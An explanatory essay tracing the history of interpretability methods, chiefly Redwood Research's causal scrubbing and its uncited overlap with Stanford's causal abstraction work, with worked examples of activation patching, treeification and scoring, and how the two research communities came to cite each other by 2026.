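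The scale behaves so oddly because the parenthesis model is extremely confident. Its loss is normally 0.0003 but rises above 4 when shuffled labels make it confidently wrong, so almost anything looks good next to that baseline. A member of the team accepted that they should have published the comparison, but still thought the explanation meaningful. Scrubbing makes some of the model's answers unreliable without lowering its confidence, so each mistake adds heavily to the loss. The team expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's predictions to a sensible level of confidence would make it do much better than a constant guess, which is plausible, but they did not present this as a result.

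Some months after publication, one of the authors wrote in a comment that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret scrubbing scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. But the author recalled scores more like 20% and 50%, which could mean an explanation was either good enough for practical purposes or practically useless. The author now proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model, and using scrubbing scores only as a guide during the search for explanations.

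Buck Shlegeris, who led the work on causal scrubbing, was harsher in a later review of the post. Shlegeris still considered the work a solid intellectual contribution and thought its measure was the most reasonable one available. But Shlegeris thought it had mainly produced negative results, which had persuaded few people outside Redwood. In Shlegeris's view, other researchers had little incentive to adopt a method that was a nuisance to implement and made their explanations look bad. Shlegeris also doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and wished the team had never tried. Another commenter replied that the method had worked well on several toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

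Another question in the review is whether the team needed the whole recursive algorithm. Shlegeris thought so, because they wanted a single number for a whole explanation and saw no way to get one without making all the replacements at once. If that is right, the recursion is the part of causal scrubbing most likely to be new, since replacing an activation with its value on another input was at least two years old.

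In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, another of the post's eight authors, dated the change of mind to late 2022. Shlegeris said that when the team scored explanations that they and others had published, the results "kind of shook us". Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was", and had found many minor rules with no compact description. Shlegeris remembered walking around an empty classroom in about December 2022, during a break in Redwood's interpretability bootcamp, and wondering whether the field was worth the effort. Looking back, both thought that Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all.

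So the doubts began around the time of the post, in which the team still expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of their future work. Within a few months they had largely moved on. This may have affected what happened to the missing citation.

### What the post cited

Redwood's post discusses related work under three headings: ablations, causal tracing, and the "heuristic explanations" of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another AI safety organisation. It mentions neither Vig and colleagues nor Geiger and colleagues.

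The Stanford papers were already missing from an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. It includes an invitation to apply for Redwood's bootcamp by 8 November, so it is at least 25 days older than the post. Its related-work section has the same three headings as the post's. The team revised that section before publishing. For example, they expanded the paragraph on causal tracing to explain that causal scrubbing solves a different problem, testing hypotheses about a whole network. The draft's acknowledgements list seven people who gave feedback, and the post's add an eighth, Neel Nanda. Any of them might have mentioned the Stanford papers, but we don't know whether anyone did.

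The missing citation affected the post's argument as well as the credit. The first two contributions Chan and colleagues listed were a formal notion of an interpretability hypothesis and an algorithm that tests such hypotheses by replacing activations. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues had published a formal notion of when a high-level model is true of a network, and a test of it that replaces activations. Chan and colleagues wrote in the draft that there had not been much work on how to evaluate explanations, but in the post they wrote only that recent papers in mechanistic interpretability had generally relied on ad hoc methods. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but a reader who knew only the post would still have thought that no general method existed.

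Shlegeris was an author of both the post and the indirect object paper, a Redwood paper that cites Vig and colleagues and the 2021 paper from Stanford. The Stanford reference was already in the Redwood paper when the team was drafting the post. This doesn't prove that Shlegeris knew the Stanford work, since co-authors don't all read every reference.

### The two exchanges

The first reader to point out the resemblance did so in the comments on the post, with a link to the Stanford AI Lab article on causal abstraction. Someone replied that causal scrubbing was "a pretty different algorithm" but conceded that it was trying to solve a related problem. The reply didn't mention the missing citation or whether the team had known of the Stanford work.

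Another commenter, who was developing a third method, disagreed with the reply. The commenter thought both groups described an explanation as a causal graph matched to the network, used the graph to make predictions about replacing activations, and tested those predictions experimentally. The commenter listed four differences and considered them all matters of implementation, but later corrected the list after underestimating the effect of treeification.

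The missing citation came up in February 2023 in a comment on a post by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT who had been thanked for feedback on causal scrubbing. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper argued that the AI safety community neglected relevant academic work. The commenter agreed and suggested that causal scrubbing might be another example of "duplicated effort / rediscovery", quoting the Stanford AI Lab's summary of its papers since 2020, but admitted they had not looked closely.

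One of the Redwood authors replied that the team had been "quite familiar" with the work of Geiger and colleagues before writing the post, and thought it importantly different. The author added, with a "whoops", that they seemed to have forgotten to cite it, and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming arXiv paper. The commenter was satisfied with this answer.

This admission is direct evidence that the team knew of the Stanford work before readers pointed it out, but left it uncited. The admission deserves some weight because it concedes a fault. However, it came only after a complaint, and forgetting is the most forgivable reason the team could have given.

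The author said that they knew the work before *writing the post*, which means before early November 2022 if we count the draft, but did not say whether they knew it when they *designed the method*. The design came first, and the acknowledgements thank a colleague, Kshitij Sachan, for contributing to early versions. The team may have worked out causal scrubbing independently and then come across the Stanford papers, or they may have read the papers first and built on them. The acknowledgements name the indirect object project and ARC's ideas as influences, which slightly favours independent design, but the team could have forgotten to acknowledge the Stanford papers, just as they forgot to cite them.

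Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. The reply to the first commenter suggests that the team may have thought the Stanford method too different to need a mention. That would be a weak reason, because the team included a paragraph on causal tracing in the post specifically to explain how it differed. The plain reading is that someone meant to add a similar paragraph on causal abstraction and nobody did, though no message or draft with such a paragraph has come to light. Nothing in the exchange points to a deliberate omission.

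The reply covers only Geiger and colleagues, not Vig and colleagues, whom nobody in either exchange asked about. That omission is easier to understand, since their gender-bias study measured the effects of components and did not test hypotheses about what they compute. But the study is older than causal tracing, which the post does discuss, and is a closer source for copying activations between real inputs.

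### The correction that did not come

The promised paper does not seem to have appeared. It doesn't turn up in searches of arXiv, and researchers still cite the forum post. In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* listed the post with its Alignment Forum address, between Vig and colleagues and the 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. The nearest thing to a successor is a 2023 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who co-wrote the post, and others. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), that paper simplified causal scrubbing by no longer requiring an explanation for every node.

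The authors could also have added a sentence to the post citing the earlier work. Copies saved in September 2025 and June 2026 contain no reference to Geiger and colleagues or to Vig and colleagues in the text or footnotes. The only links to the Stanford work are in the comments, so a newcomer who reads just the post will miss them.

The team had also said that they might add the comparison with a constant guess, but the results table in the main post still lacked it in June 2026, so the citation was not the only omission left uncorrected. By the time of the February exchange, Redwood was already losing faith in this line of research. That may well explain why the correction never came, since a team that has given up on a method has little reason to write the paper or tidy the post. But it can't explain why the citation was left out originally, when the team was still enthusiastic.

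## How far causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are the same method

The Redwood author who admitted to the missing citation thought the Stanford work importantly different from causal scrubbing, but the commenter who was developing a third method saw only four differences of implementation:

| | Causal scrubbing | Stanford papers of 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output type | The high-level graph can end in something simpler than the network's graph, such as true or false instead of a loss | The high-level model and the network give the same type of output |
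| Error measure | Average result after all the replacements | Size of the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis holds perfectly |
| High-level values | A replacement must leave the node's high-level value unchanged | A replacement may change the value, and the high-level model predicts the result |
| Replacements per run | As many as the hypothesis allows | One |

Much of this list soon went out of date because, in January 2023, Geiger and colleagues extended their theory to several simultaneous replacements and had the researcher decide in advance how to translate the network's output into the high-level model's. They measured partial success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead of looking for the largest perfect set.

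Their example was a network that takes two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to swap one pair's variable, and 531,441 ways to swap both pairs' variables from separate sources. They had trained the network to follow the algorithm, and it passed every test.

Another reader concluded that the only remaining difference was in high-level values. The commenter agreed that this was the most important remaining difference, but thought that the error measures also differed. They do, because IIA checks after each swap whether the two outputs match, while causal scrubbing averages the network's results before making any comparison.

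The change to several replacements per run fixed a weakness. Suppose a network has five units that each test whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority result. Someone wrongly proposes that two units test only whether the number is at least 5, two test only whether it is at most 10, and one makes the full test. Under this hypothesis, the output is true if at least four of the five tests succeed.

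Swapping one unit at a time never exposes the mistake, because the other four units still determine the network's output and the high-level model never predicts a change either. The mistake shows up if we take 1 as the base and copy the first two units from a run on 7. The high-level model then has four successful tests and predicts "true", while the network has only two active units out of five and still outputs "false". Causal scrubbing also exposes the mistake. If the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, all equally likely, the normal network outputs "true" a third of the time and the scrubbed one only 11/48 of the time, or about 23%.

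### The same operation in two tests

In June 2023, the commenter and two co-authors, one of whom had co-written the causal scrubbing post, published a much longer comparison on the Alignment Forum. They wrote that the approaches had developed "mostly independently". This is some evidence that Redwood Research designed its method without drawing on the Stanford papers, though the claim comes partly from someone involved and includes no dates.

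Causal scrubbing's resampling ablations and causal abstraction's interchange interventions are the same basic operation, since both copy activations from other inputs. Neither requires the researcher to know how the network encodes a feature.

Both tests are limited because researchers don't know how to translate activations into high-level values. Swapping activations is meant to avoid the need for that translation, but checking whether an intermediate activation has the right value after a swap would require it. In practice, both groups therefore compare only final outputs. Even an IIA of 100% doesn't prove that a high-level model with several intermediate variables is a full causal abstraction of the network. The 2021 proof covers only high-level models with one intermediate variable.

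The two groups use the high-level model differently, however. In the OR network, copying node A from (8, 0, 4) into (1, 0, 7) should change the answer from false to true, and an interchange test checks that it does. Causal scrubbing doesn't allow this swap, because the first number exceeds 3 in only one of the inputs. It uses the high-level graph only to choose swaps that should be harmless, and the researcher then compares the network's behavior with and without them.

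A hypothesis can do well under causal scrubbing even if its high-level graph gives the wrong answers. In an appendix, Redwood Research described a model that is asked to guess the last bit of a scrambled number, which it can do no better than chance. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and abstains in hard ones, averaging 0.25 points.

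Someone might now propose the hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. To scrub a hard round, we replace the input with one for which the hypothesis gives the same output. Half of these replacements are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that bit, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points in half of the hard rounds. Its average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the original model's average. An interchange test would show that the hypothesis is false before any swap, since the high-level model outputs a bit in hard rounds and the network outputs "I don't know". Such a high score would also alert a careful user of causal scrubbing, but a smaller increase could hide something that the hypothesis leaves out.

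The groups also choose their swaps differently. Geiger and colleagues defined IIA as an equally weighted average over all possible swaps, and noted that other weightings might suit some applications. Redwood's procedure uses a maximum-entropy rule instead. A commenter who answered the June comparison from Redwood's side considered this rule important to the method, but didn't consider the ban on changing high-level values fundamental. The commenter said that nobody had yet written up a version without the ban.

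### What treeification adds

The commenter initially thought that causal scrubbing performed only a subset of the Stanford swaps, which would make it a weaker test. They later withdrew this claim because they had overlooked treeification, which makes separate copies for each path.

The June comparison explains the effect with a graph of four nodes. A is the input, B reads A, C reads A and B, and the output D reads B and C. Three paths run from input to output: A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D. Suppose B copies the input, C adds A and B, and D adds B and C. The output is then three times the input, because each path contributes the input once.

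| Graph | Values used | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Input 1, no replacement | 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 |
| Original | Input 1, with B from a run on 10 | 10 + (1 + 10) = 21 |
| Original | Input 1, with B from a run on 10 and C from a run on 100 | 10 + 200 = 210 |
| Treeified | 10 along A-B-D, 100 along A-B-C-D, 1 along A-C-D | 10 + (1 + 100) = 111 |

In the original graph, no swap can make the output depend on three inputs. D depends only on B and C, so replacing both removes the base input's effect on the result. The treeified graph has one copy of B for D and another for C, and the output 111 has one digit from each path.

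Causal scrubbing can therefore put a network into states that ordinary interchange interventions never produce, so a hypothesis that passes tests using those interventions might fail under causal scrubbing. The three authors gave no example of a hypothesis that fails for this reason alone, and the commenter was unsure how common or serious such disagreements between the methods are.

The drawback is that the number of paths grows exponentially, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Ordinary interventions partly share this problem, because the number of sets of nodes a researcher could swap also grows exponentially. The authors thought a modest random sample of these sets would probably be enough.

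They also said that causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods only in its treeification. The commenter from Redwood's side preferred to call causal scrubbing more expressive. With separate copies of head 0 in layer 0, a researcher can state that it matters to head 5 in layer 1 and to nothing else, whereas on the original graph head 0 is a single node that is either important or not. Both descriptions are accurate, because a hypothesis about separate paths is a more detailed claim, which permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

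Redwood's method lets researchers redraw a network in several ways, including treeification, splitting a head's output into parts and merging components. The commenter from Redwood's side saw no reason to treat heads as the right units just because the architecture has heads. One of the comparison's authors worried that if researchers can redraw the network without limit, a hypothesis stops being a precise claim about the original computation. The commenter replied that the graph is mainly an aid to reasoning and not something researchers care about in itself.

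Redwood Research's rules give the worry some basis. Redwood acknowledges in the appendix that a researcher may replace the whole network with a lookup table of its answers or, if the network never makes a mistake, replace its loss with the constant zero. Redwood intended causal scrubbing to check whether an interpretation is faithful, and left it to researchers to propose interpretations that describe a mechanism. Causal abstraction similarly allows a high-level variable to stand for a large group of neurons without describing their internal workings.

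Treeification also resembles Pearl's earlier example of path-specific effects. The graph of A, B, C and D has the same shape as the graph in that example, and the two copies of B do the same job as Pearl's two values of Z. Pearl needed only two values for each variable, one for each treatment. Redwood Research drew a separate random input for each branch, using a hypothesis about what the nodes compute to decide which inputs could be drawn.

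### Comparing averages or single inputs

Worked examples of errors that cancel appear in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. One network adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Its average error is therefore 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Change to the last number | Share of runs | Error after scrubbing |
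|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. Random labels would give an error of 6, so the network isn't doing badly enough to make the result meaningless. Comparing individual runs would show that the output had changed in half of the cases. A false hypothesis can pass in this way only if the network makes mistakes, because a replacement can't improve on a perfect answer.

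Redwood Research deliberately chose averages because a network's individual outputs contain noise, and a test that compared every output would require the researcher to explain that noise. Even a network with random weights would need a detailed explanation. In a reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a commenter added that the average is sometimes what we want to explain. For example, a safety researcher may ask why a model does well on a test set, hoping to predict whether it will do well elsewhere.

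That is a good reason to report the average, but a weak reason to report only the average. A reader of the appendix imagined a network that computes sin(*x*) and a scrubbed version that computes cos(*x*). If the labels are all zero, both have the same average squared error over a full cycle, although they are different functions. The reader suggested also measuring how far the scrubbed outputs are from the original ones. One author replied that this would still miss some errors. If a network computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*), a hypothesis that includes only one of the three terms reproduces every output exactly, so it passes even though it omits the other two. According to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, people at Redwood had begun to look at the loss on individual inputs by March 2023.

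The choice of measure is separate from the rest of the algorithm. For example, a researcher could treeify a graph, make all the permitted replacements and compare the outputs one at a time. The author who began the discussion thought several such choices were historical accidents, and that researchers could combine the parts of the two methods differently.

### Hypotheses on which the methods disagree

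The third method in the June comparison, locally consistent abstraction, checks one step of the computation at a time. It uses an explicit translation τ from activations to high-level values, which the researcher can train a program to find. For each high-level node, the condition is

high-level step(τ(inputs to the node)) = τ(network step(inputs to the node)).

Local checks require that computing one step in the network and then translating the result into the high-level model gives the same answer as translating first and then computing the step in that model. Full causal abstraction requires every variable to agree after every intervention, while interchange tests and causal scrubbing check only the final output. A full causal abstraction also passes the interchange tests and the local checks. Apart from these implications, passing one method's test is not thought to guarantee passing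 another's.

Three kinds of hypothesis separate the methods:

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange tests | Local checks | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node just stores the whole input | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The output is constant, and the hypothesis adds invented mechanisms | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The network averages two copies of a mechanism, and the hypothesis includes one | Fails | Fails | Often passes | Fails |

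The first hypothesis is a version of the claim that everything matters. Causal scrubbing always accepts this claim because the claim permits no replacements. An interchange test rejects the hypothesis immediately. In the OR network, for example, the high-level model would output the complete input, such as (5, 6, 7), while the network outputs "true".

Causal abstraction also allows a hypothesis that explains nothing, since every network is a perfect causal abstraction of itself. Both methods therefore need a separate preference for small explanations. In reply to a similar complaint, a Redwood researcher said the team had experimented with using gradient descent to find hypotheses, with a penalty for each extra dimension of the residual stream that a hypothesis used.

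For the second kind, suppose a network outputs "true" on every input and has a hidden unit that always holds 0. Someone proposes that the unit tests whether the first number exceeds 3, and that the high-level model does not use the result. No swap changes either output, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score on every output-only test. A method that examines intermediate values rejects it, because no translation can turn a constant 0 into "true" for some inputs and "false" for others. Few real networks have a constant output, but any invented mechanism that doesn't affect the final answer can pass output-only tests in the same way. Both methods share this weakness, and neither group's choice of swaps can remove it.

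The duplicated mechanism is an example of what the local method misses. A single copy does produce the right answer when each step is checked separately. But replacing the other copy's activation with one from elsewhere shifts the average, and the explanation fails. A researcher who plans to edit activations needs to know about both copies, while one who only wants to predict the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs may not.

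Small errors also count differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum in high-precision arithmetic, and the high-level model runs the same equations at lower precision. The local error at each step is small. But a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations end up in completely different states, and the explanation scores very badly on any test of the final output.

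The authors expected the methods to agree in most practical cases. A stricter test makes an acceptable explanation harder to find, and nobody had shown that passing one makes an explanation more reliable on new kinds of input, so they did not conclude that the strictest test is best.

### Special cases of a general theory

In their 2025 article, Geiger and colleagues went further and presented mediation analysis, path patching and causal scrubbing as cases of causal abstraction.

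For mediation, they rewrote the total, direct and indirect effects as interchange interventions. They then considered the case where the whole effect passes through a set of activations, Z, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. The two are equal for every pair of inputs exactly when we can simplify the network to a chain, input → Z → output, with no arrow that bypasses Z. In the network with Y = A + B + 2AB, A alone has an indirect effect of 1 out of a total of 4, so it doesn't form such a chain. A and B together have an indirect effect of 4, so they do form one.

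This equivalence applies to complete mediators, but the gender-bias study mostly measured partial ones. The definitions still cover partial effects, but mediating 5% of an effect does not make a neuron a high-level variable in a true causal model of the network.

Path patching needs one interchange intervention inside another, which Geiger and colleagues call a recursive interchange intervention. The researcher sets the receiver to a value from a run that is itself patched, so the receiver may never take this value on any single input.

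Causal scrubbing fits less easily. The natural approach would be to show that scrubbing tests whether the researcher's high-level graph is an abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues don't do this, because scrubbing never intervenes on that graph and only uses it to choose inputs. They construct a different high-level model with three variables:

- X is the input.
- Z is a switch, 0 for the untouched network and 1 for a scrubbed one.
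- Y is the output. If Z is 0, Y is whatever the network normally produces, and if Z is 1, Y is the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

This model is a true abstraction of the network if scrubbing preserves the behaviour. The researcher's hypothesis, including its claims about what each node computes, is part of the instructions for flipping the switch rather than one of the three variables. Geiger and colleagues use almost the same model for ordinary ablations, and note that ablation studies test whether a network uses a concept but don't describe how.

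The restatement also changes some details. It gives each unimportant connection its own random input, whereas in Redwood's default these connections share one. Its score counts outputs that equal the desired one, which matches Redwood's measure when performance means accuracy. Redwood usually averaged a loss, which would require a different similarity function, and the theory permits this.

Causal scrubbing may have been new even though it fits into this theory, because the theory also covers methods that are older than it or were developed for other purposes. The same article covers LIME, a 2016 method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to a network's behaviour on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues say that LIME's inventors did not conceive it as a causal method. They also show how to compute interchange interventions with integrated gradients, another method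 that began with a different purpose. The definitions of direct and indirect effects date from 1992 and 2001, well before constructive abstraction.

The theory also had to grow to cover so much. The 2025 treatment of scrubbing uses recursive interventions and "interventionals", neither of which was in the 2021 paper. An interventional can change how a component computes its value instead of just fixing the value. The general framework confirms that the two procedures share the swap, but to find out what was new in December 2022, we have to compare Redwood's post with what the Stanford group had published by then.

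By that comparison, Redwood's basic operation already existed, as did the idea of testing a high-level graph by matching its nodes to parts of a network. Treeification had a partial precedent in path-specific effects. The Stanford papers of 2020 and 2021 have no counterpart to the procedure that turns a complete hypothesis into a full set of random replacements, made together along every path. With the 2021 method, a researcher could test whether a head represents the relation between two phrases, but would have had to redraw the network's graph before testing whether that head matters for only one later head.

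## How the two literatures came to cite each other, 2023 to 2026

Redwood Research never added the missing citation to its post on causal scrubbing, but elsewhere the two literatures were citing each other within about two years. Alignment researchers began to credit the academic work of 2020 and 2021 for activation patching. By July 2024, the Stanford group's main theoretical paper had a section on causal scrubbing.

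### New credits for activation patching

In a December 2022 glossary, Nanda credited activation patching to the ROME paper. The abstract of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024), written in 2023, cites Vig and colleagues instead. It also calls activation patching a standard technique and lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for it.

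The paper examined how much the results of patching depend on the way researchers corrupt the input and measure the output, and found that these choices could change the conclusions. This was a reason to look further back in the literature, because anyone comparing variants of a technique has to find out who has used it and under what names.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, April 2024) lists four other names for the technique: interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, which it treats as the most general. It cites 24 works that use some version of the technique. The first six are academic papers from 2019 to 2021, including the gender-bias study, the agreement study and three papers by Geiger and co-authors. The ROME paper is seventh and causal scrubbing is ninth.

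The list is broad enough to include Soulos and colleagues, who added fitted vectors to a network's state rather than copying activations from another run. It doesn't include Pearl or Robins and Greenland, so a reader would reach the statistical literature only through the references in the listed papers.

Heimersheim and Nanda also explain how terms differ between papers. They call the run that receives the copied activation the "destination", and note that the Stanford papers call it the "base". They advise against the name "causal tracing" because some people use it for any copying from a clean run into a corrupted one, and others only for the version with random noise. Nanda had used it in the broader sense a year earlier. They use "denoising" for copying from clean to corrupted and "noising" for the reverse.

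For a general introduction, they send readers to ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers, and to Nanda's online glossary, whose 2022 version credited the ROME paper. Unless Nanda had updated the entry, a newcomer could read the correct citation in the paper and then find an incorrect one in the glossary.

### Three versions of the Stanford paper

On the academic side, the Stanford group's theoretical paper incorporated work from alignment researchers over the same period. Its versions from January 2023, July 2024 and May 2025 show roughly when that work was added.

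| | January 2023 | July 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Subject in the title | Faithful model interpretation | Mechanistic interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Circuits thread and Anthropic's transformer work | Cited | Cited | Cited |
| Redwood's indirect object paper | Not cited | Cited | Cited |
| Causal scrubbing | Not cited | In the abstract, with its own section | In the abstract, with its own section |

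The Stanford group was already reading some of the other community's work in January 2023. Geiger and colleagues summarised the Circuits thread and three papers from Anthropic, all published online outside the usual conferences and journals, and presented circuit-based explanations as a special case of causal abstraction. They left out both Redwood works, but the indirect object paper was less than three months old and the causal scrubbing post only a month old, so the omission is weak evidence about whether they read the forums.

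Vig and colleagues reported that they could split the total effect of attention heads into direct and indirect effects that add up to it. The same version cites this result but wrongly says it applied to a small set of neurons.

The first version of the paper was about "explainable AI", but by July 2024 it was about mechanistic interpretability. In the introduction, Geiger and colleagues cite the gender-bias and agreement studies, the Circuits thread, causal scrubbing and the indirect object paper together as examples of the field. They cite causal scrubbing as an AI Alignment Forum post, with its web address, even though their paper was under review at a journal.

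Geiger and colleagues also proposed using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms for the swap, but not for the comparison with a high-level model. Researchers had been using "activation patching" more loosely. They note that Zhang and Nanda, and Heimersheim and Nanda, count ablations as activation patching, while others include changes closer to steering. Heimersheim and Nanda had cited the Stanford papers in April, so by July each group was citing the other on what to call the operation.

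In a new footnote in the May 2025 version, Geiger and colleagues report Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument that "mechanistic interpretability" often signals a cultural identity within the alignment community. They cite the Circuits work, the indirect object paper and a paper by Nanda as examples of that community. They cite the gender-bias study, the ROME paper and their own work as examples of the term's narrow technical sense, which is causal analysis of a model's internal mechanisms.

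Most of these works were in one list a year earlier. The new division is by community rather than by method, since the indirect object paper is as much a causal analysis as the ROME paper. Causal scrubbing is in neither group, although it is still in the abstract and still has its own section. The paper now cites both literatures but marks the boundary between them more explicitly than before.

The paper was submitted to the journal in January 2023, revised in December 2024, and spent over two years there in all. This was a good reason to update its references, whereas no editor or reviewer was waiting for Redwood to revise its post.

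### Shared events and a shared benchmark

In December 2023, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel discussion with members of both communities. That same month, Geiger (2023) addressed an alignment audience in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*. Geiger said its members might know interchange interventions as activation patching, and that everything in mechanistic interpretability could be understood within causal abstraction. Geiger also thought that probes and visualisations would not identify the mechanisms researchers sought, and that the field needed benchmarks to measure its progress.

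The talk introduced distributed alignment search, which applies the swap to features spread over several neurons. Suppose a network stores one quantity as the sum of two neurons' activations and another as their difference. The activations are (3, 1) on the base input and (0, 2) on the source input. We want to give the base run the source's sum, which is 2, without changing its difference.

| What we swap | Neurons afterwards | Sum | Difference |
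|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| The first neuron | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| The second neuron | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| The sum | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Swapping either neuron changes both quantities, and neither swap gives the sum we want. Distributed alignment search rotates the coordinates so that the sum has its own axis, swaps the value on that axis, and rotates back. Researchers find the rotation by training it until swaps in the network have the effects that the high-level model predicts.

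In July 2024, Lawrence Chan, Geiger, Nanda and others organised a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML. Chan was first author of the causal scrubbing post, which had not cited the Stanford papers on which Geiger was first author. Geiger later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with many others, including David Bau, who had worked on the ROME paper, and Stephen Casper, who had complained in 2023 that the AI safety community neglected academic research. The co-authors may not have agreed on everything, but by then the two communities could at least publish a joint list of unsolved problems.

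Also in 2025, Aaron Mueller, Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and others released the benchmark that Geiger had asked for, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the components and connections that a model needs for a task. One task is the indirect object problem from Redwood's paper. The causal variable track compares methods for finding where a model stores a variable from a high-level model, and scores them with interchange interventions.

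The tracks roughly follow the two traditions. The circuit track includes attribution patching, which approximates the kind of effect that Vig and colleagues measured. The causal variable track includes sparse autoencoders, which became popular mainly through Anthropic and the alignment forums. Distributed alignment search did best on that track, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The track suits distributed alignment search because the method trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring.

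### A survey organised by mediators

In March 2026, *Computational Linguistics*, one of the field's main academic journals, published the final version of the survey by Mueller and colleagues. Its 13 authors include a researcher at Anthropic and Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the gender-bias and ROME papers. An earlier version was titled as a history and survey of "causal interpretability", but the published title uses "mechanistic interpretability for NLP" instead. Both academic groups had therefore adopted the alignment community's name for the field while that community was starting to cite their work.

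Mueller and colleagues group studies by mediator, the kind of unit a study treats as a cause of the model's behaviour, whereas earlier surveys had grouped them by method. A mediator might be a neuron, an attention head, a whole activation vector or a direction that mixes many neurons. They ask how fine-grained each unit is, whether the effect has to pass through it, and whether it belongs to the model or comes from a separately trained tool. The choice of unit determines which search methods are available. Researchers can test attention heads one at a time, for example, but have to learn a direction from data.

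The survey also traces the measurement back to its statistical sources, citing both Robins and Greenland and Pearl for direct and indirect effects. Its own definition is broader than theirs, however. For a measure *m* of the model's behaviour, the indirect effect of a mediator is

*m* in a normal run − *m* with the mediator set to another value.

Activation patching can replace an activation with its value on a different input, its average over many inputs, a constant such as zero, or its normal value with noise added. Pearl's natural indirect effect uses only the value the mediator would have under the other treatment.

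In the earlier network with Y = A + B + 2AB, the natural indirect effect of A is 1 in one direction and 3 in the other. If we run the network on *x* = 1 and set A to its average over the two inputs, 0.5, the output falls from 4 to 2.5. By the survey's definition, this drop of 1.5 is an indirect effect, but it equals neither of the natural indirect effects.

This breadth lets the survey cover ablations and patching under one heading, but two papers can now use "indirect effect" for different quantities. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the ways of choosing the replacement value are distinct operations that identify different kinds of components, and they discuss them in an appendix.

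They also define what counts as success for three different aims:

- To explain a behaviour, a researcher needs an account that uses few components, covers many inputs, leaves other behaviours out and stays true to the model. People also have to be able to understand it.
- To check an existing hypothesis, the researcher needs to know whether interventions change the model's behaviour as the hypothesis predicts. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy.
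- To edit a model, the researcher mainly needs the edit to work, with few changes and on new inputs.

A survey based on mediation analysis relies on the Stanford group's measure for testing hypotheses. Redwood complained of ad hoc evaluation in December 2022, and Mueller and colleagues still described most evaluations as ad hoc in 2026.

### Names and credits in 2026

By 2026, "activation patching" had become the usual name for copying activations between runs. "Interchange intervention" remained in use mainly among researchers who compare a network with a high-level model. Citations had also become more even. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, for example, cites both literatures.

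In 2026, Christopher Potts, a co-author of most of the Stanford papers, described the origins of activation patching. As far as he knows, Vig and colleagues were the first to develop the technique for neural networks. Geiger then rediscovered it independently, building on the work of Beckers and Halpern. Potts also thinks Wang and colleagues coined the name "activation patching".

Potts gave this account six years after the event, but it deserves some weight because it credits another group with being first. It also addresses whether the Stanford group took the technique from the gender-bias study, which the published record left open. If Potts is right, activation patching was independently rediscovered, but this happened between two academic groups in 2020, not on an alignment forum in 2022. The Stanford group followed normal practice and cited the other paper at length.

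Forum writers have also begun to engage with the details of the academic theory. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* disputes definitions of abstraction like the one in the 2025 Stanford article. If a model has two binary inputs that are always equal, a high-level model can satisfy the definition and still make a wrong prediction when they differ. A defender could reply that the two models agree on every input that can occur. The post answers that researchers want to understand an algorithm so that they can predict what it will do in other cases. Redwood had acknowledged a similar weakness in causal scrubbing, which can't distinguish between features that always occur together.

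### Sparse autoencoders and causal methods

The two communities still publish in different places. The Stanford theory and the mediation survey appeared in journals, while Anthropic puts much of its interpretability research on its own website. In December 2025, Nanda and others argued, again in a forum post, that the field should stop trying to fully reverse-engineer large models and aim for more practical results.

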